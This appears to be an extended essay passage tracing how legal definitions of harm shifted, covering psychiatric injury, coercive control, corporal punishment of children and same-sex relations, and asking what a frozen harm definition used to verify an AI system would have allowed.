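The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction but widened the meaning of "actual bodily harm". Hobhouse reasoned that a person's body includes the nervous system and the brain, so the phrase can cover psychiatric injury, but not "mere emotions such as fear or distress nor panic". A prosecutor who alleges psychiatric injury must call an expert to prove it, unless the defence admits it. No expert had examined Martins's state of mind, so the allegation should not have gone to the jury. Hobhouse expected such cases to be very rare, because he knew of none reported since the early 1950s.

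In *Regina v. Burstow; Regina v. Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, decided two appeals together. Over three months in 1994, Ireland repeatedly telephoned three women, mostly at night, and said nothing, though he sometimes breathed heavily. Burstow refused to accept that a woman had ended their relationship. For eight months in 1995 he made silent and abusive calls, turned up at her home and workplace, secretly photographed her and her family, and sent her a menacing note. Ireland's victims suffered psychiatric illness, and Burstow's victim developed severe depression. Both men pleaded guilty, received three years in prison, and appealed, arguing that their conduct was not an offence under the Offences Against the Person Act 1861.

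The Lords dismissed both appeals. Lord Steyn agreed that Victorian legislators would not have had psychiatric illness in mind, but thought this did not matter, because the Act was "always speaking" and judges should read it in the light of current science. "Bodily harm" therefore included recognisable psychiatric illness.

Burstow's lawyers also argued that nobody can "inflict" harm without applying force to a body. They relied on *Clarence*, the 1888 case in which a husband infected his wife with gonorrhoea. Steyn replied that the judges in *Clarence* had not been considering psychiatric injury, and that people now quite naturally speak of inflicting it. In Ireland's case, section 47 also required an assault, which means at least making someone expect immediate violence. The Lords held that a silent caller can commit an assault, depending on the facts, if the woman who answers fears that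 he may be about to arrive at her door.

Suppose a drafter in 1960 had frozen the definition of "bodily harm" as a list of injuries to skin, flesh and bone. An AI system verified against that list could have phoned the three women every night, because none of the effects on them was listed. In reality, pestering people by telephone had been an offence since 1984, but the maximum sentence was six months, which Steyn thought might be too little for someone who had made his victims seriously ill.

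Both courts included mental illness in "bodily harm" because the mind depends on the brain, which is part of the body. But ordinary fear also depends on the brain, as Steyn himself observed, and both courts excluded it, so their reasoning does not explain the limit they set. They set it at a medical diagnosis, probably because experts could testify about one and because some limit was needed to stop every assault from becoming an assault with bodily harm.

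### Where the phrase stopped

The Court of Appeal decided *R v D* (2006), which lawyers usually call *R v Dhaliwal*, on the basis of this limit. In February 2005 a woman killed herself after an argument in which her husband struck her on the forehead. Her diary, her relatives' statements, and police and medical records suggested that he had abused her for years, mostly psychologically but sometimes physically. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter and inflicting grievous bodily harm.

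Three experts studied the evidence about Mrs D, whom none of them had met. One psychiatrist diagnosed a depressive disorder. Another found no identifiable psychiatric illness, although he thought the abuse would have affected how her mind worked. A clinical psychologist found a "psychological injury", with features of depression and post-traumatic stress, but not enough to diagnose either. Because the experts disagreed, the prosecution conceded that no jury could be sure she had been ill. It argued instead that psychological injury short of a recognised illness should also count as bodily harm.

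The judges refused to move the line because earlier decisions bound them. They also thought that moving it would make the law uncertain and leave courts to sort out conflicting medical opinion in a developing field. The husband was acquitted without a trial. The judges said that the case would have gone ahead if prosecutors had relied on the first psychiatrist alone, though the question of whether the abuse had caused the death would have remained.

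Also in 2006, another English court held that a man who cut off his girlfriend's ponytail without her consent could be guilty of causing actual bodily harm, because hair is part of the body. English law could therefore treat a painless haircut as bodily harm, but it excluded the psychological effects of years of abuse unless they amounted to a recognized psychiatric illness. I doubt anyone drafting a definition of harm from scratch would have chosen that combination.

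### What "violence" means in a housing statute

Five years later the UK Supreme Court interpreted a different word, "violence", more broadly. Under the Housing Act 1996, a person counts as homeless if staying in her home would probably lead to "domestic violence" against her. Councils may not weigh local housing shortages against such a claim. In 2006 the Court of Appeal had held that violence meant physical contact.

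Mrs Yemshaw left her husband in August 2008 with their two small children and asked Hounslow council for help. She told housing officers that he shouted at her in front of the children and gave her no housekeeping money, and that she feared he would hit her if she confronted him. He had never hit her or threatened to, so the officers decided she was not homeless.

In *Yemshaw v London Borough of Hounslow* (2011), all five UK Supreme Court judges allowed Ms Yemshaw's appeal and sent the case back to the council. Lady Hale's leading judgment began with ordinary English, in which people speak of violent language and violent feelings as well as violent blows. She then turned to official uses of the term "domestic violence". A United Nations committee had included mental harm in its account of gender-based violence in 1992, and a House of Commons committee had included emotional abuse in 1993,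 so the wider meaning was available before Parliament passed the Act. Her main argument was that this meaning served the Act's purpose, which was to spare people from having to live in a home where they were at risk of harm. She therefore adopted a definition from the family courts, covering physical violence, threatening or intimidating behaviour, and any other abuse that may give rise to a risk of harm.

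Lord Rodger agreed, since a narrower reading would play down how serious psychological harm can be. Lord Brown had "very real doubts" that Parliament had meant anything beyond physical violence. Dave (2011) notes in *The brilliant Baroness*, a housing-law blog post, that Brown also thought victims of physical violence needed rehousing more urgently than victims of psychological abuse. Brown did not feel strongly enough to dissent.

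Brown's point about urgency deserves more weight than he gave it. Councils have few homes to offer, and a family that moves up the queue moves ahead of another. Hale answered that the test concerns future risk, so an applicant must show that abuse will probably happen if she stays.

Some lawyers liked the result but not the method. One reader of Dave's post complained that the judges had overridden the will of Parliament, and *Interpreting Statutory Purpose*, an academic article, questions whether Hale identified the Act's purpose correctly. Hale and Brown differed partly over what "violence" had meant in 1996, only fifteen years earlier, so freezing the word's 1996 meaning would still have left later readers to argue about what that meaning was. Parliament ended the argument over this statute in 2021 by writing "domestic abuse" into it.

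### An offence for a pattern of behaviour

*Yemshaw* helped people who wanted to leave, but it did not make psychological abuse a crime. In March 2013 the government widened its working definition of domestic violence to cover patterns of controlling behaviour. Parliament then made controlling or coercive behaviour an offence in section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, and smb.london's *Controlling Coercive Behaviour* (2021) traces the offence to the 2013 change. The offence came into force on 29 December 2015, according to Robertson's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour* (2016).

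A prosecutor must prove four things:

- The defendant repeatedly or continuously behaved in a controlling or coercive way towards someone.
- The two were "personally connected", for example as spouses, partners or relatives.
- The behaviour had a serious effect on the victim. Either she feared violence on at least two occasions, or she suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted her daily life.
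- The defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would have that effect.

The maximum sentence is five years. Defendants have a defence if they believed they were acting in the other person's best interests and their behaviour was reasonable, as it might be when someone stops a confused relative from going out alone at night. Someone who made the victim fear violence cannot use this defence.

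Under section 76, prosecutors do not need a diagnosis. They could probably have charged Mrs D's husband with this offence, though not with causing her death. But the first version did not cover former partners who lived apart, although abuse often continues after a couple separates. Parliament had to amend it, and the change took effect in 2023, less than eight years after the offence began.

Scottish legislators went further in the *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018*. Under its first part, *Offence as to domestic abuse*, a prosecutor must show that a reasonable person would think the behaviour likely to cause a partner or ex-partner physical or psychological harm, and that the defendant intended such harm or was reckless about it. According to the Act's official notes, the prosecutor does not have to prove that the victim suffered any harm.

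The Scottish Act also lists typical effects of abuse, such as isolating people from their friends, monitoring their daily activities, or humiliating them. It counts fear, alarm and distress as psychological harm. Hobhouse had ruled in 1993 that fear and distress were not bodily harm. Within twenty-five years, legislators in the same country had included both in a different definition of harm.

Two Australian states have since passed similar laws. The table compares the four offences.

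| Place | In force since | Who is covered | What the prosecutor must show about harm | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2015 | Partners, ex-partners, relatives | A serious effect on the victim | 5 years |
| Scotland | 2019 | Partners, ex-partners | Harm was likely | 14 years |
| New South Wales | July 2024 | Partners, ex-partners | Fear of violence or serious disruption of daily life was likely | 7 years |
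| Queensland | May 2025 | Partners, ex-partners, relatives, informal carers | Harm was likely | 14 years |

Unlike the British offences, both Australian offences also require an intention to coerce or control. Queensland's definition of harm is much broader than "bodily harm" and includes damage to a person's emotional or financial well-being.

An AI guardrail has to work before anyone knows how the victim will react. The Scottish and Australian approach is therefore a closer fit than the English test, which depends on how a particular person responds.

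Convictions for controlling or coercive behaviour in England and Wales have lagged far behind recorded offences. Police recorded about 25,000 offences in the year to March 2020 and about 45,000 in the year to March 2024, according to official statistics. In 2019 the courts convicted only about 300 people of it as their main offence. That figure leaves out defendants convicted mainly of something more serious, such as an assault, and a case can take more than a year to reach court, but the gap is still very large. A pattern of behaviour over months is harder to prove than a punch, and some victims do not want to give evidence. The rise in recorded offences probably reflects greater awareness among police and victims at least as much as any increase in abuse.

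### Are these offences too vague?

Critics object that people cannot tell in advance what such laws forbid. Section 76 does not define "controlling" or "coercive", and words like "serious" and "substantial" leave much to the jury's judgment. Couples often argue about money, friends and jealousy, and behaviour that distresses one person may not bother another. A reader of Dave's post similarly complained that the new definition of violence in *Yemshaw* let each housing officer apply her own standard. A broader worry is what the psychologist Nick Haslam calls concept creep, the gradual spread of words such as "abuse" to milder cases.

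Defenders can reply that the offences have limits. One unkind remark is not enough, the effect must be serious or harm likely, and a defendant can argue that he behaved reasonably. Criminal courts already ask juries what a reasonable person would have thought or done. Hale made much the same reply about housing officers. She considered their decisions about abuse no harder than many others they have to make.

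The reply seems right for courts, which can hear both sides and correct one another on appeal. It is less reassuring for someone writing a specification for a machine to check, because the machine needs a threshold for "serious" and a model of the reasonable person. Medical experts told the Law Commission in the 1990s that the boundary between psychiatric illness and ordinary distress was a large grey area, so requiring a recognised psychiatric illness is a less precise test than it looks. In Mrs D's case, a harm predicate that used this test would have returned "harm" or "no harm" depending on which psychiatrist supplied the diagnosis.

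## What would an earlier definition have said about hitting a child?

In April 1860 Thomas Hopley, who ran a small private school in Eastbourne, beat a pupil named Reginald Cancellor late at night with a stick and a skipping rope. Reginald was slow at his lessons, and Hopley took this for stubbornness. He had written to Reginald's father for permission to punish the boy severely, and the father had agreed. Reginald died that night, and a jury convicted Hopley of manslaughter.

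In *Regina v Hopley* (1860), Chief Justice Cockburn told the jury that a parent, or a teacher to whom the parent had delegated authority, could use "moderate and reasonable corporal punishment" to correct a child. He said the punishment was unlawful if the adult acted out of rage, hit too hard or for too long, or used a dangerous instrument. As of 2026, parents can still rely on a narrower version of this defence in England but not in Wales.

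### Writing the defence as a formula

Suppose a mother slaps her six-year-old son on the leg because he ran into the road. It stings, and the red mark fades within an hour. To encode Cockburn's rule, let $F$ be 1 if an adult uses force on a child that would be an assault if the child were an adult. Let $A$ be 1 if the person is a parent or acts with a parent's authority, and $P$ be 1 if the purpose is correction. Let $s$ be the severity of the punishment and $r$ the greatest severity that counts as reasonable. Then

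$$\text{harm} = F \times \bigl(1 - A \times P \times [s \le r]\bigr),$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the punishment is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. For the mother's slap every term is 1, so the result is 0, or no harm. If a passing stranger had slapped the boy in the same way, $A$ would be 0 and the result would be 1.

Hale's rule on rape in marriage also depended on who the two people were, but it had no counterpart to $r$. In Cockburn's rule, most of the difficulty lies in $r$, and he did not give it a value. In 1880 a Member of Parliament complained that magistrates had fined a head teacher for hitting a pupil. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, replied that schoolmasters could use a reasonable amount of corporal punishment and that magistrates decided what was reasonable. Indian judges also adopted Cockburn's rule, in a case involving a schoolmaster,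 which is on the legal database Indian Kanoon. In *R v H* (2001) the Court of Appeal said an English jury should consider the nature, context and duration of the punishment, its physical and mental effects, the child's age and characteristics, and the adult's reasons.

A drafter in 1860 could have frozen $r$ at the level that juries then accepted, or frozen the rule "whatever a jury finds reasonable". These would have agreed at first, then diverged as juries became less tolerant. Neither would have classified the mother's slap as harm. The public argument at the time seems to have been mainly about severity. The Spectator's *Spare the Rod and Spoil the Child*, published that July, called the case a lesson to parents and schoolmasters about the "severe" system of schooling. A drafter who listened to the critics would probably have chosen a lower $r$ and kept the rest of the formula.

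### From the birch to the smack

Courts and legislators restricted the hitting of children in stages, starting with beatings by the state. On the Isle of Man, which has its own laws, a court sentenced fifteen-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for assault. EachOther, a human rights news site, describes how two policemen held him over a table while a third beat his bare skin. His father watched, and went for one of the policemen after the third stroke. The birch did not cut Tyrer's skin, but he was sore for about a week and a half.

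The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978) that the birching was a degrading punishment, which Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids. The vote was six to one, according to a Council of Europe resolution. The judges did not consider the beating severe enough to be torture or inhuman punishment. They accepted that Tyrer had suffered no lasting physical effects, but criticised the authorities for treating him as an object in their power. They added that a degrading punishment remains degrading even if it deters crime. In their ruling they called the Convention a "living instrument", to be read in the light of present-day conditions.

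The island's senior judge then told the courts that birching breached the Convention. But three years later, a minister told Parliament that the Manx legislature had still not repealed the law (Hansard, 1981). Anyone who copied a definition from the Manx statute book in 1981 would have recorded birching as permitted, although the courts could no longer order it.

In 1979, Sweden became the first country to ban all corporal punishment of children. Swedish legislators had removed parents' special defence to assault years earlier, but many parents still thought they were allowed to hit their children. The new law therefore stated the ban explicitly, but added no penalty of its own.

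The next important British case concerned a boy known in court as A, who was nine when his stepfather beat him several times with a garden cane, hard enough to leave bruises. Prosecutors charged the stepfather with assault causing actual bodily harm. He argued that the beatings were reasonable punishment of a difficult child, and a jury acquitted him in 1994. In *A v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court held unanimously that English law had failed to protect the boy from treatment contrary to Article 3. The jury had applied much the same test as Cockburn's, under which a modern jury could still excuse a caning as "reasonable".

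By then Parliament had banned corporal punishment in state schools, and in 1999 it extended the ban to private schools in England. Teachers therefore lost the defence that Cockburn had described in a teacher's trial, but parents kept it. As late as December 2004, the Court of Appeal restated in *Attorney-General's Reference (No.105 of 2004)* that a parent could use reasonable corporal punishment and that anything beyond it was a crime, though not one that always required a prison sentence.

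Section 58 of the Children Act 2004, which took effect a month later, set an upper limit on $r$. Parents in England and Wales could no longer plead reasonable punishment if the charge was cruelty, wounding, or causing actual or grievous bodily harm, but they could still plead it against common assault, the least serious kind. Guidance for prosecutors put the boundary at roughly a temporary reddening of the skin. The limit depended on the meaning of "bodily harm", which the courts had widened a decade before.

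In 2003 the Scottish Parliament forbade parents to shake a child, hit a child on the head or use an implement, and left other blows to the old test of reasonableness. It abolished the defence altogether from November 2020, and the Welsh Parliament did the same from March 2022. In the formula, abolishing the defence deletes everything after $F$.

The table applies four rules to three cases. The last column uses the definition of corporal punishment adopted by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which covers any punishment in which an adult uses force to cause "some degree of pain or discomfort, however light".

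| Case | Hopley, 1860 | England, 2026 | Wales, 2026 | UN committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mother slaps her son's leg to correct him, and the redness fades | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A father canes his son for lying and leaves bruises | Up to the jury | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A stranger slaps a boy's leg for being noisy | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

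The answer in the first row depends on which side of the Welsh border the slap happens. The river Wye separates the Welsh town of Chepstow from England, and a family can walk across the bridge in a few minutes. The boy feels the same slap in both countries, but in Wales his mother has committed an assault, while in England she has a defence. The Welsh police may well offer her help with parenting instead of prosecuting her.

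England looks unlikely to change its law soon. In June 2026 the Department for Education said it had no plans to do so, according to MyJoyOnline's *Smacking children could lead to lower GCSE grades, study suggests*. A proposal to remove the defence in Northern Ireland has also failed, according to The Christian Institute, which welcomed the outcome in *NI successfully avoids proposed smacking ban*.

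Elsewhere the number of bans has grown quickly. At the end of 2000, eleven countries had a full ban, covering homes as well as schools. The campaign group End Corporal Punishment now counts 70, including Thailand, Switzerland and the Czech Republic, which all joined in 2025. Another 25 governments have committed to a ban. But the 70 countries contain only about 15% of the world's children, so someone drafting a definition of harm who counted children instead of governments would still find that the law usually permits slapping a child.

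American parents may legally hit their children in every state, and most Americans have supported this for as long as pollsters have asked. Since 1986, the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, has included a question on whether a child sometimes needs "a good, hard spanking". More than four in five adults agreed that year. In 2014, 76% of men and 65% of women agreed, according to an analysis by the research group Child Trends, reported by Live Science. By 2018, overall agreement had fallen to about two in three. Many people have answered the survey online since 2021, which makes later results harder to compare with earlier ones. A definition of harm based on majority opinion in any year from 1986 to 2018 would have permitted something harder than the mother's slap.

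### What happens to children whose parents hit them?

In 1860 a defender of corporal punishment could claim that it did a child good. Researchers have since tested that claim in hundreds of studies, and most have concluded that it is false.

In 2016, Elizabeth Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor published the best-known meta-analysis of spanking. It pooled 75 earlier studies covering about 161,000 children, according to Scientific American, and left out harsher punishments. Children whose parents spanked them did worse on average on 13 of 17 outcomes, such as aggression and mental health problems. On the other four, the difference was too small to tell from chance. Many of the studies measured the spanking and the behaviour at the same time, so they could not show which came first.

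Heilmann, Mehay and colleagues (2021), in *Physical punishment and child outcomes*, dealt with that problem by accepting only studies that followed children over time and took account of how they behaved at the start. They found 69. Many drew on the same few surveys, so they counted each survey once per outcome, which left 64 independent results:

- 38 (59%) linked physical punishment to worse outcomes later.
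- 15 (23%) found no significant link.
- 11 (17%) were mixed.

None of the studies found an overall benefit, though four subgroups did better. The evidence was strongest for aggression and other disruptive behaviour, which got worse in 13 of 19 samples, and weaker for anxiety and depression, which got worse in five of ten. Five of the seven studies that examined frequency found that more frequent punishment went with worse outcomes. Heilmann and colleagues counted how often researchers found a link without weighing the size of the effect, so their percentages don't measure how much difference a slap makes. Nearly 90% of the articles came from the United States.

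The World Health Organization's *Corporal punishment of children* (2025) went further, calling the evidence of harm "overwhelming" and claiming that no study has found any positive effect. The second claim is too strong, given the four subgroups in the 2021 review. WHO based the report on a review of existing publications, and one of the report's four outside reviewers was Gershoff, who co-wrote both the 2016 and 2021 papers. Its conclusion is therefore not very independent of theirs.

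WHO also cites a figure that helps with the American bias. Across 49 low- and middle-income countries, young children who had experienced corporal punishment were about 24% less likely to be developmentally on track. Jorge Cuartas, another of WHO's reviewers, led a larger project on such countries, with Gershoff among his co-authors. They published their plan in advance, as *Physical punishment and child, adolescent, and adult outcomes*, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. In it they wrote that they expected harm because children may copy their parents' aggression, trust their parents less and become more alert to threats. In 2025 they reported on 195 studies, in which physical punishment was associated with worse results on 16 of 19 outcomes. They found no clear link with the other three, which were cognitive skills, motor skills and child labour.

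The most recent British study followed about 19,000 children born between 2000 and 2002. Heilmann, who led it, found that those whose parents had smacked them were 5.7 percentage points more likely to fall short of five good passes in the exams that English pupils take at sixteen. MyJoyOnline's report notes that the study cannot prove smacking caused the difference. Ellie Lee, a family researcher who supports a campaign against a smacking ban, found the results plausible but objected to looking for single causes.

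### Larzelere's objections

Robert Larzelere, an American psychologist, has argued for decades that such studies present punishment as a cause of bad behaviour when it is a response to it. *The Intervention Selection Bias* (Larzelere, Kuhn and Johnson, 2004) compares punishment with other interventions, including hospital treatment. People in hospital are more likely to die than people at home, mainly because they were already ill. Parents likewise punish difficult children more, and those children tend to stay difficult.

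Studies that adjust for a child's earlier behaviour reduce this bias, but they don't remove it if they measure that behaviour imperfectly. A simple model shows how much can remain. Suppose spanking has no effect at all and children's true behaviour never changes. Let $\gamma$ be the correlation between true misbehaviour and spanking, and $\rho$ the reliability of the questionnaire that measures misbehaviour at the start, where 1 is perfect. After adjusting for the questionnaire, a researcher would still find an apparent effect of

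$$\frac{\gamma(1-\rho)}{1-\gamma^2\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.8, which are plausible values, this comes to about 0.06.

Larzelere and his colleagues complain about effects of almost exactly this size. Larzelere, Cox and Smith (2010), in *Do nonphysical punishments reduce antisocial behavior more than spanking*, found 14 studies that adjusted for earlier behaviour. The significant effects of ordinary spanking were 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations of later misbehaviour per standard deviation of spanking. On a scale like IQ, with a standard deviation of 15, that is about one point.

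They then ran the same kind of analysis on other responses to bad behaviour, and found that grounding a child and sending the child to a psychotherapist also appeared to do harm. All these effects, including spanking's, lost statistical significance when they used a more thorough measure of the child's earlier problems. Unless therapy makes children antisocial, which few people believe, the method must be measuring something other than the effect of the treatment.

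Their other complaint is that researchers group mild punishment with severe punishment. Seven of the 14 studies combined ordinary spanking with acts such as shaking, hitting with an object or name-calling. Larzelere and Baumrind (2010) distinguish "spanking prohibition" from "conditional spanking", the view that a mild spank can be acceptable in some circumstances, in practice an open-handed swat on the bottom of a child aged two to six when milder discipline has failed. A 2005 meta-analysis by Larzelere and Kuhn found that such spanking reduced defiance or antisocial behaviour better than 10 of 13 alternatives. Some of that evidence comes from small clinical trials in which a mild spank enforced a time-out. In at least one of them, briefly shutting the child in a room worked just as well.

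According to *Physical punishment of children by US parents*, Christopher Ferguson, another psychologist, pooled studies of the long-term effects and found them harmful but "trivial to small". A newer meta-analysis by researchers on this side of the dispute covers 47 studies and 12,727 participants, PsyPost's *Does spanking harm child development* reports. It used two statistical methods. One adjusts for a child's earlier score, which can leave some bias towards finding harm, for the reason shown in the formula. The other measures the change in each child's score. It can err towards finding a benefit, because parents tend to spank when a child is behaving at his worst, and he would probably have improved anyway.

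### How good are the replies?

Heilmann and colleagues agree that bad behaviour leads to more punishment, but argue that this cannot explain all the results. Fifteen of their studies estimated effects in both directions at once, and punishment still predicted worse behaviour. Children's anxiety and vocabulary did not affect how much their parents hit them, so there is less reason to suspect reverse causation for those outcomes, but the evidence of harm is also patchier.

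Three studies, in the United States, Japan and Colombia, matched children whose parents hit them with similar children whose parents didn't, and all three found worse results among the children who were hit. Matching only accounts for characteristics the researchers measured, though. Two other studies compared changes in punishment with changes in the same child's behaviour, which removes any fixed difference between families. But a child going through a difficult period will misbehave more and get smacked more at the same time.

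Randomised trials come closest to settling the question. Researchers would not assign parents to spank their toddlers for years, but two studies used trials of programmes that led parents to hit less. Behaviour improved among the children whose parents cut down the most. At least one of the programmes also got parents to read to their children more, so the reduction in spanking may not explain all of the improvement.

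Researchers have better answered the complaint about mixing mild and severe punishment. Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor restricted their analysis to spanking and still found the links. One study in the 2021 review separated mild from harsh spanking between the ages of six and eight. Mild spanking did not predict later misbehaviour, which supports Larzelere, but it did predict harsh spanking the following year. That finding supports the warning in WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) that even light punishment can escalate.

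Frequent or harsh punishment very probably does damage. The measured effects of an occasional mild slap are small enough that confounding could explain most or all of them, and there is little sign of lasting benefit.

Evidence about harm to children also does not show what a ban would achieve. In Sweden, 83% of adults surveyed in 1958 recalled being slapped as children, compared with 27% in 2011, but the decline had begun before the ban. WHO cites a comparison of 24 mostly poorer countries, nine of them with bans, in which bans were not consistently associated with parents using less corporal punishment. In the first five years after New Zealand's ban, the police prosecuted only severe acts, such as kicking, and no one went to prison, which is reassuring given opponents' fear that a ban turns ordinary parents into criminals.

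### What a drafter would have to decide

The English judges who abolished the marital rape exemption did not need a new finding about the effects of rape, but views on hitting children shifted partly because beliefs about its effects changed. A Victorian father who beat his son for the boy's own good expected the beating to help him, and that expectation now looks wrong. If he had accepted the modern evidence, he could have changed his mind about beating without changing his values.

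But the European judges in *Tyrer* did not rely on long-term effects, and neither does the UN committee. Its definition covers any painful punishment "however light", so it would still cover the mother's slap even if Larzelere were right about everything. Supporters of a ban often argue from equality. They say that people object to a man slapping his colleague without needing evidence of lasting damage, and that the same standard should apply to children.

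Defenders of smacking can answer that parents have to do many things to children that would be wrong between adults. For example, a father may confine his daughter to her room for the evening, but he may not do that to another adult. This is a fair answer to the claim that children and adults must always have identical protection. It doesn't show that parents have to hit their children, and the lack of evidence for lasting benefits makes that harder to argue.

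Someone who freezes a definition of harm today must therefore decide whether the slap at Chepstow has lasting effects, and whether momentary pain and humiliation count as harm if it doesn't. A drafter who is confident that they do can follow the Welsh rule, which would still be right if the drafter were wrong about lasting effects. Under the English rule the mother isn't punished, but English ministers don't claim that her slap is harmless, so copying their statute would again treat a decision not to punish as a finding of no harm.

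A drafter could tell the system to follow the law wherever it is used. An AI system that advises parents would then refuse to recommend a smack in Chepstow, in Wales, but could recommend one across the bridge in England. A guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose could instead give weight to both Gershoff's and Larzelere's theories and adjust those weights as better studies arrive. But it could not determine from studies of exam results or aggression whether the pain of a smack is itself a harm.

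## What would an earlier definition have said about same-sex relationships?

A definition of harm copied from English law in 1860 would have included sex between men, even when both consented. Most people in Britain now see nothing wrong with consensual sex between men, so under the historical test the definition contained a false harm. It would also have allowed a man to force sex on his wife and, within limits, to beat his children.

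### What English law punished

In 1533 Parliament made buggery a capital crime. The word covered anal sex with a man or a woman, and sex with an animal. England hanged the last men for it in 1835. Section 61 of the *Offences Against the Person Act 1861* replaced the death penalty with a prison sentence of ten years to life. The same Act punishes "bodily harm", but a prosecutor under section 61 did not have to show that anyone had been harmed, and a willing partner was also guilty of the crime.

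According to a summary from Fordham University, these laws did not specifically cover other sexual acts between men. That changed in August 1885, when Parliament was debating a bill to protect girls and raise the age of consent to 16. History of Parliament's *‘Abominable, unutterable, and worse than fables’* (2025) recounts that the Liberal MP Henry Labouchere added a clause about men. MPs passed the clause in the early hours of the morning, with only a handful present, according to LGBT History UK's *Labouchere Amendment of 1885*.

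The clause became section 11 of the *Criminal Law Amendment Act, 1885*, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book. A man who committed "gross indecency" with another man, "in public or private", faced up to two years in prison, with or without hard labour. Section 11 did not define gross indecency or mention consent. Labouchere told the House that he wanted to extend protection against such assaults to males over thirteen, but his wording also covered consenting adults. Courts convicted Oscar Wilde under section 11 in 1895 and the mathematician Alan Turing in 1952.

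Section 11 also punished anyone who procured such an act. An AI system verified against that section could hardly have run a dating service for gay men, because introducing two of them might have counted as procuring the offence.

Neither Act applied to sex between women. In 1921 MPs voted to extend the 1885 offence to women, but the House of Lords refused, partly because peers feared that a law would publicise something most women had never heard of. A drafter who copied the statutes into a definition of harm would therefore have included sex between men but not between women.

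The answer also depended on the country. French revolutionaries left sodomy out of their new penal code in 1791, so a drafter in Paris in 1860 would have permitted it, while a drafter in London would have forbidden it.

### Bentham's search for a victim

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, looked for harm in same-sex relationships in about 1785 and found none. He was too anxious about the reaction to publish his essay, *Offences Against One's Self*, which first appeared in print in 1978.

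He first asked whether sex between men hurt anyone directly, and concluded that it did not, because both partners were willing and enjoyed it. If one of them was unwilling, that was a different offence, "a kind of rape". Next he asked whether it alarmed other people, as a burglary alarms the neighbours. He thought it gave them no reason for alarm, because it involved only those who chose to take part. The example might lead others to do the same, but if the act was harmless, imitating it was harmless too.

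Bentham then took up the harms that other writers had alleged:

- Montesquieu thought the practice weakened men. Bentham replied that it was common among the Greeks and Romans, who had a reputation for being tougher and braver than any modern nation.
- Voltaire thought it would end the human race if it became general. Bentham estimated that men needed less than a hundredth of their sexual capacity to keep up the population. By Voltaire's reasoning, he added, monks deserved a worse punishment than sodomites.
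- Others feared that men would neglect women. Bentham took this more seriously, because women's interests counted as much as men's. He answered that men would still marry for children, family alliances and companionship.

His evidence from ancient history was mostly anecdote, but his opponents had little evidence of any kind.

The remaining harm was the disgust many people felt at sex between men. Bentham's essay calls such sex an abomination, so he at least wrote as if he shared their disgust. He counted disgust as a real pain but argued that it did not justify punishing anyone. He thought the disgust came from prejudice, which argument could reduce. He also objected that a rule letting people punish whatever disgusted them would have no limit and would justify the Portuguese in burning Jews.

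A modern drafter could not copy Bentham's essay unchanged. Much of it concerns the Greek and Roman "love of boys", and his argument depends on whether the partners were willing, with no minimum age. A definition based on the essay and frozen in 1785 would have matched later views on relationships between men but missed the harm done to children.

### Mill's harm principle

Bentham left his argument in manuscript, but John Stuart Mill published a general rule in *On Liberty* (1859) that could have supported the same conclusion. Under this rule, now called the harm principle, society may use force or moral pressure against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good.

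Mill narrowed the loose phrase "harm to others". He placed in the private sphere anything that affects other people only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". He also excluded from harm "constructive injury" to society, meaning conduct that breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person. He thought society could put up with that inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

Mill also did not count distaste as an injury. He asked readers to imagine a country with a Muslim majority that bans pork because most people there find eating it revolting. Their disgust is sincere, but Mill thought the public had no business interfering with personal tastes. Some people worried that private conduct could set a bad example. Mill argued that if the conduct really damages those who engage in it, onlookers will usually see the damage and be put off.

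*On Liberty* does not discuss sex between men. Mill came closest to the subject in a private diary, printed in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXVII*. In March 1854 he wrote that people should regard whatever anyone freely does in sexual relations as "an unimportant and purely private matter", unless it produces children. He did not mention same-sex relations, but his words are broad enough to include them.

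### Wolfenden, Devlin and Hart

A century later, in December 1953, the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, told the House of Commons that homosexuals were a danger to others, especially the young. The British government then asked a committee led by John Wolfenden, the head of a university, to consider the question. The committee began work in 1954 and reported in 1957. It recommended, with one member dissenting, that sex in private between consenting men aged 21 or over should no longer be a crime.

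The Wolfenden committee examined three alleged harms. It found no evidence that homosexuality endangered the health of society. It accepted that homosexuality could damage a marriage, but so could adultery, which was not a crime. It rejected the fear that men who slept with men would turn to boys, because witnesses with experience of both men attracted to adults and men attracted to boys said that the first group seldom did so. The committee concluded that some private immorality was "not the law's business".

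Patrick Devlin, a senior judge, attacked that conclusion in a 1959 lecture, which Harcourt (1999) quotes at length in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*. Devlin thought the committee was wrong to look only for injury to individuals. He argued that the law also had to protect society, which depends on a "community of ideas, political and moral". If its members stop sharing a morality, society may fall apart, so he thought the law may punish private immorality much as it punishes treason. He judged what society could not tolerate by the strong disapproval of an ordinary reasonable person, such as a juror.

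Harcourt shows that readers have interpreted Devlin in two ways. On one reading, he thought immorality should be a crime because it is wrong. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen had openly taken this position in 1873, when he argued against Mill that the law should punish gross wickedness whether or not anyone needs protection from it. On the other reading, Devlin accepted that the law needs a harm to justify punishment, and claimed that immorality causes one by weakening society itself.

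H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, replied that the claim about society needed evidence and that Devlin had none. He compared the claim to the Emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He also thought Devlin had confused a society with the morality it holds at a given moment. On that view, any change in moral opinion destroys the society by definition, whereas Hart thought a society could survive a change in its members' views about sex. Hart added, much as Bentham had, that people would have no freedom if the law punished them for what they did in private merely because knowing about it distressed others.

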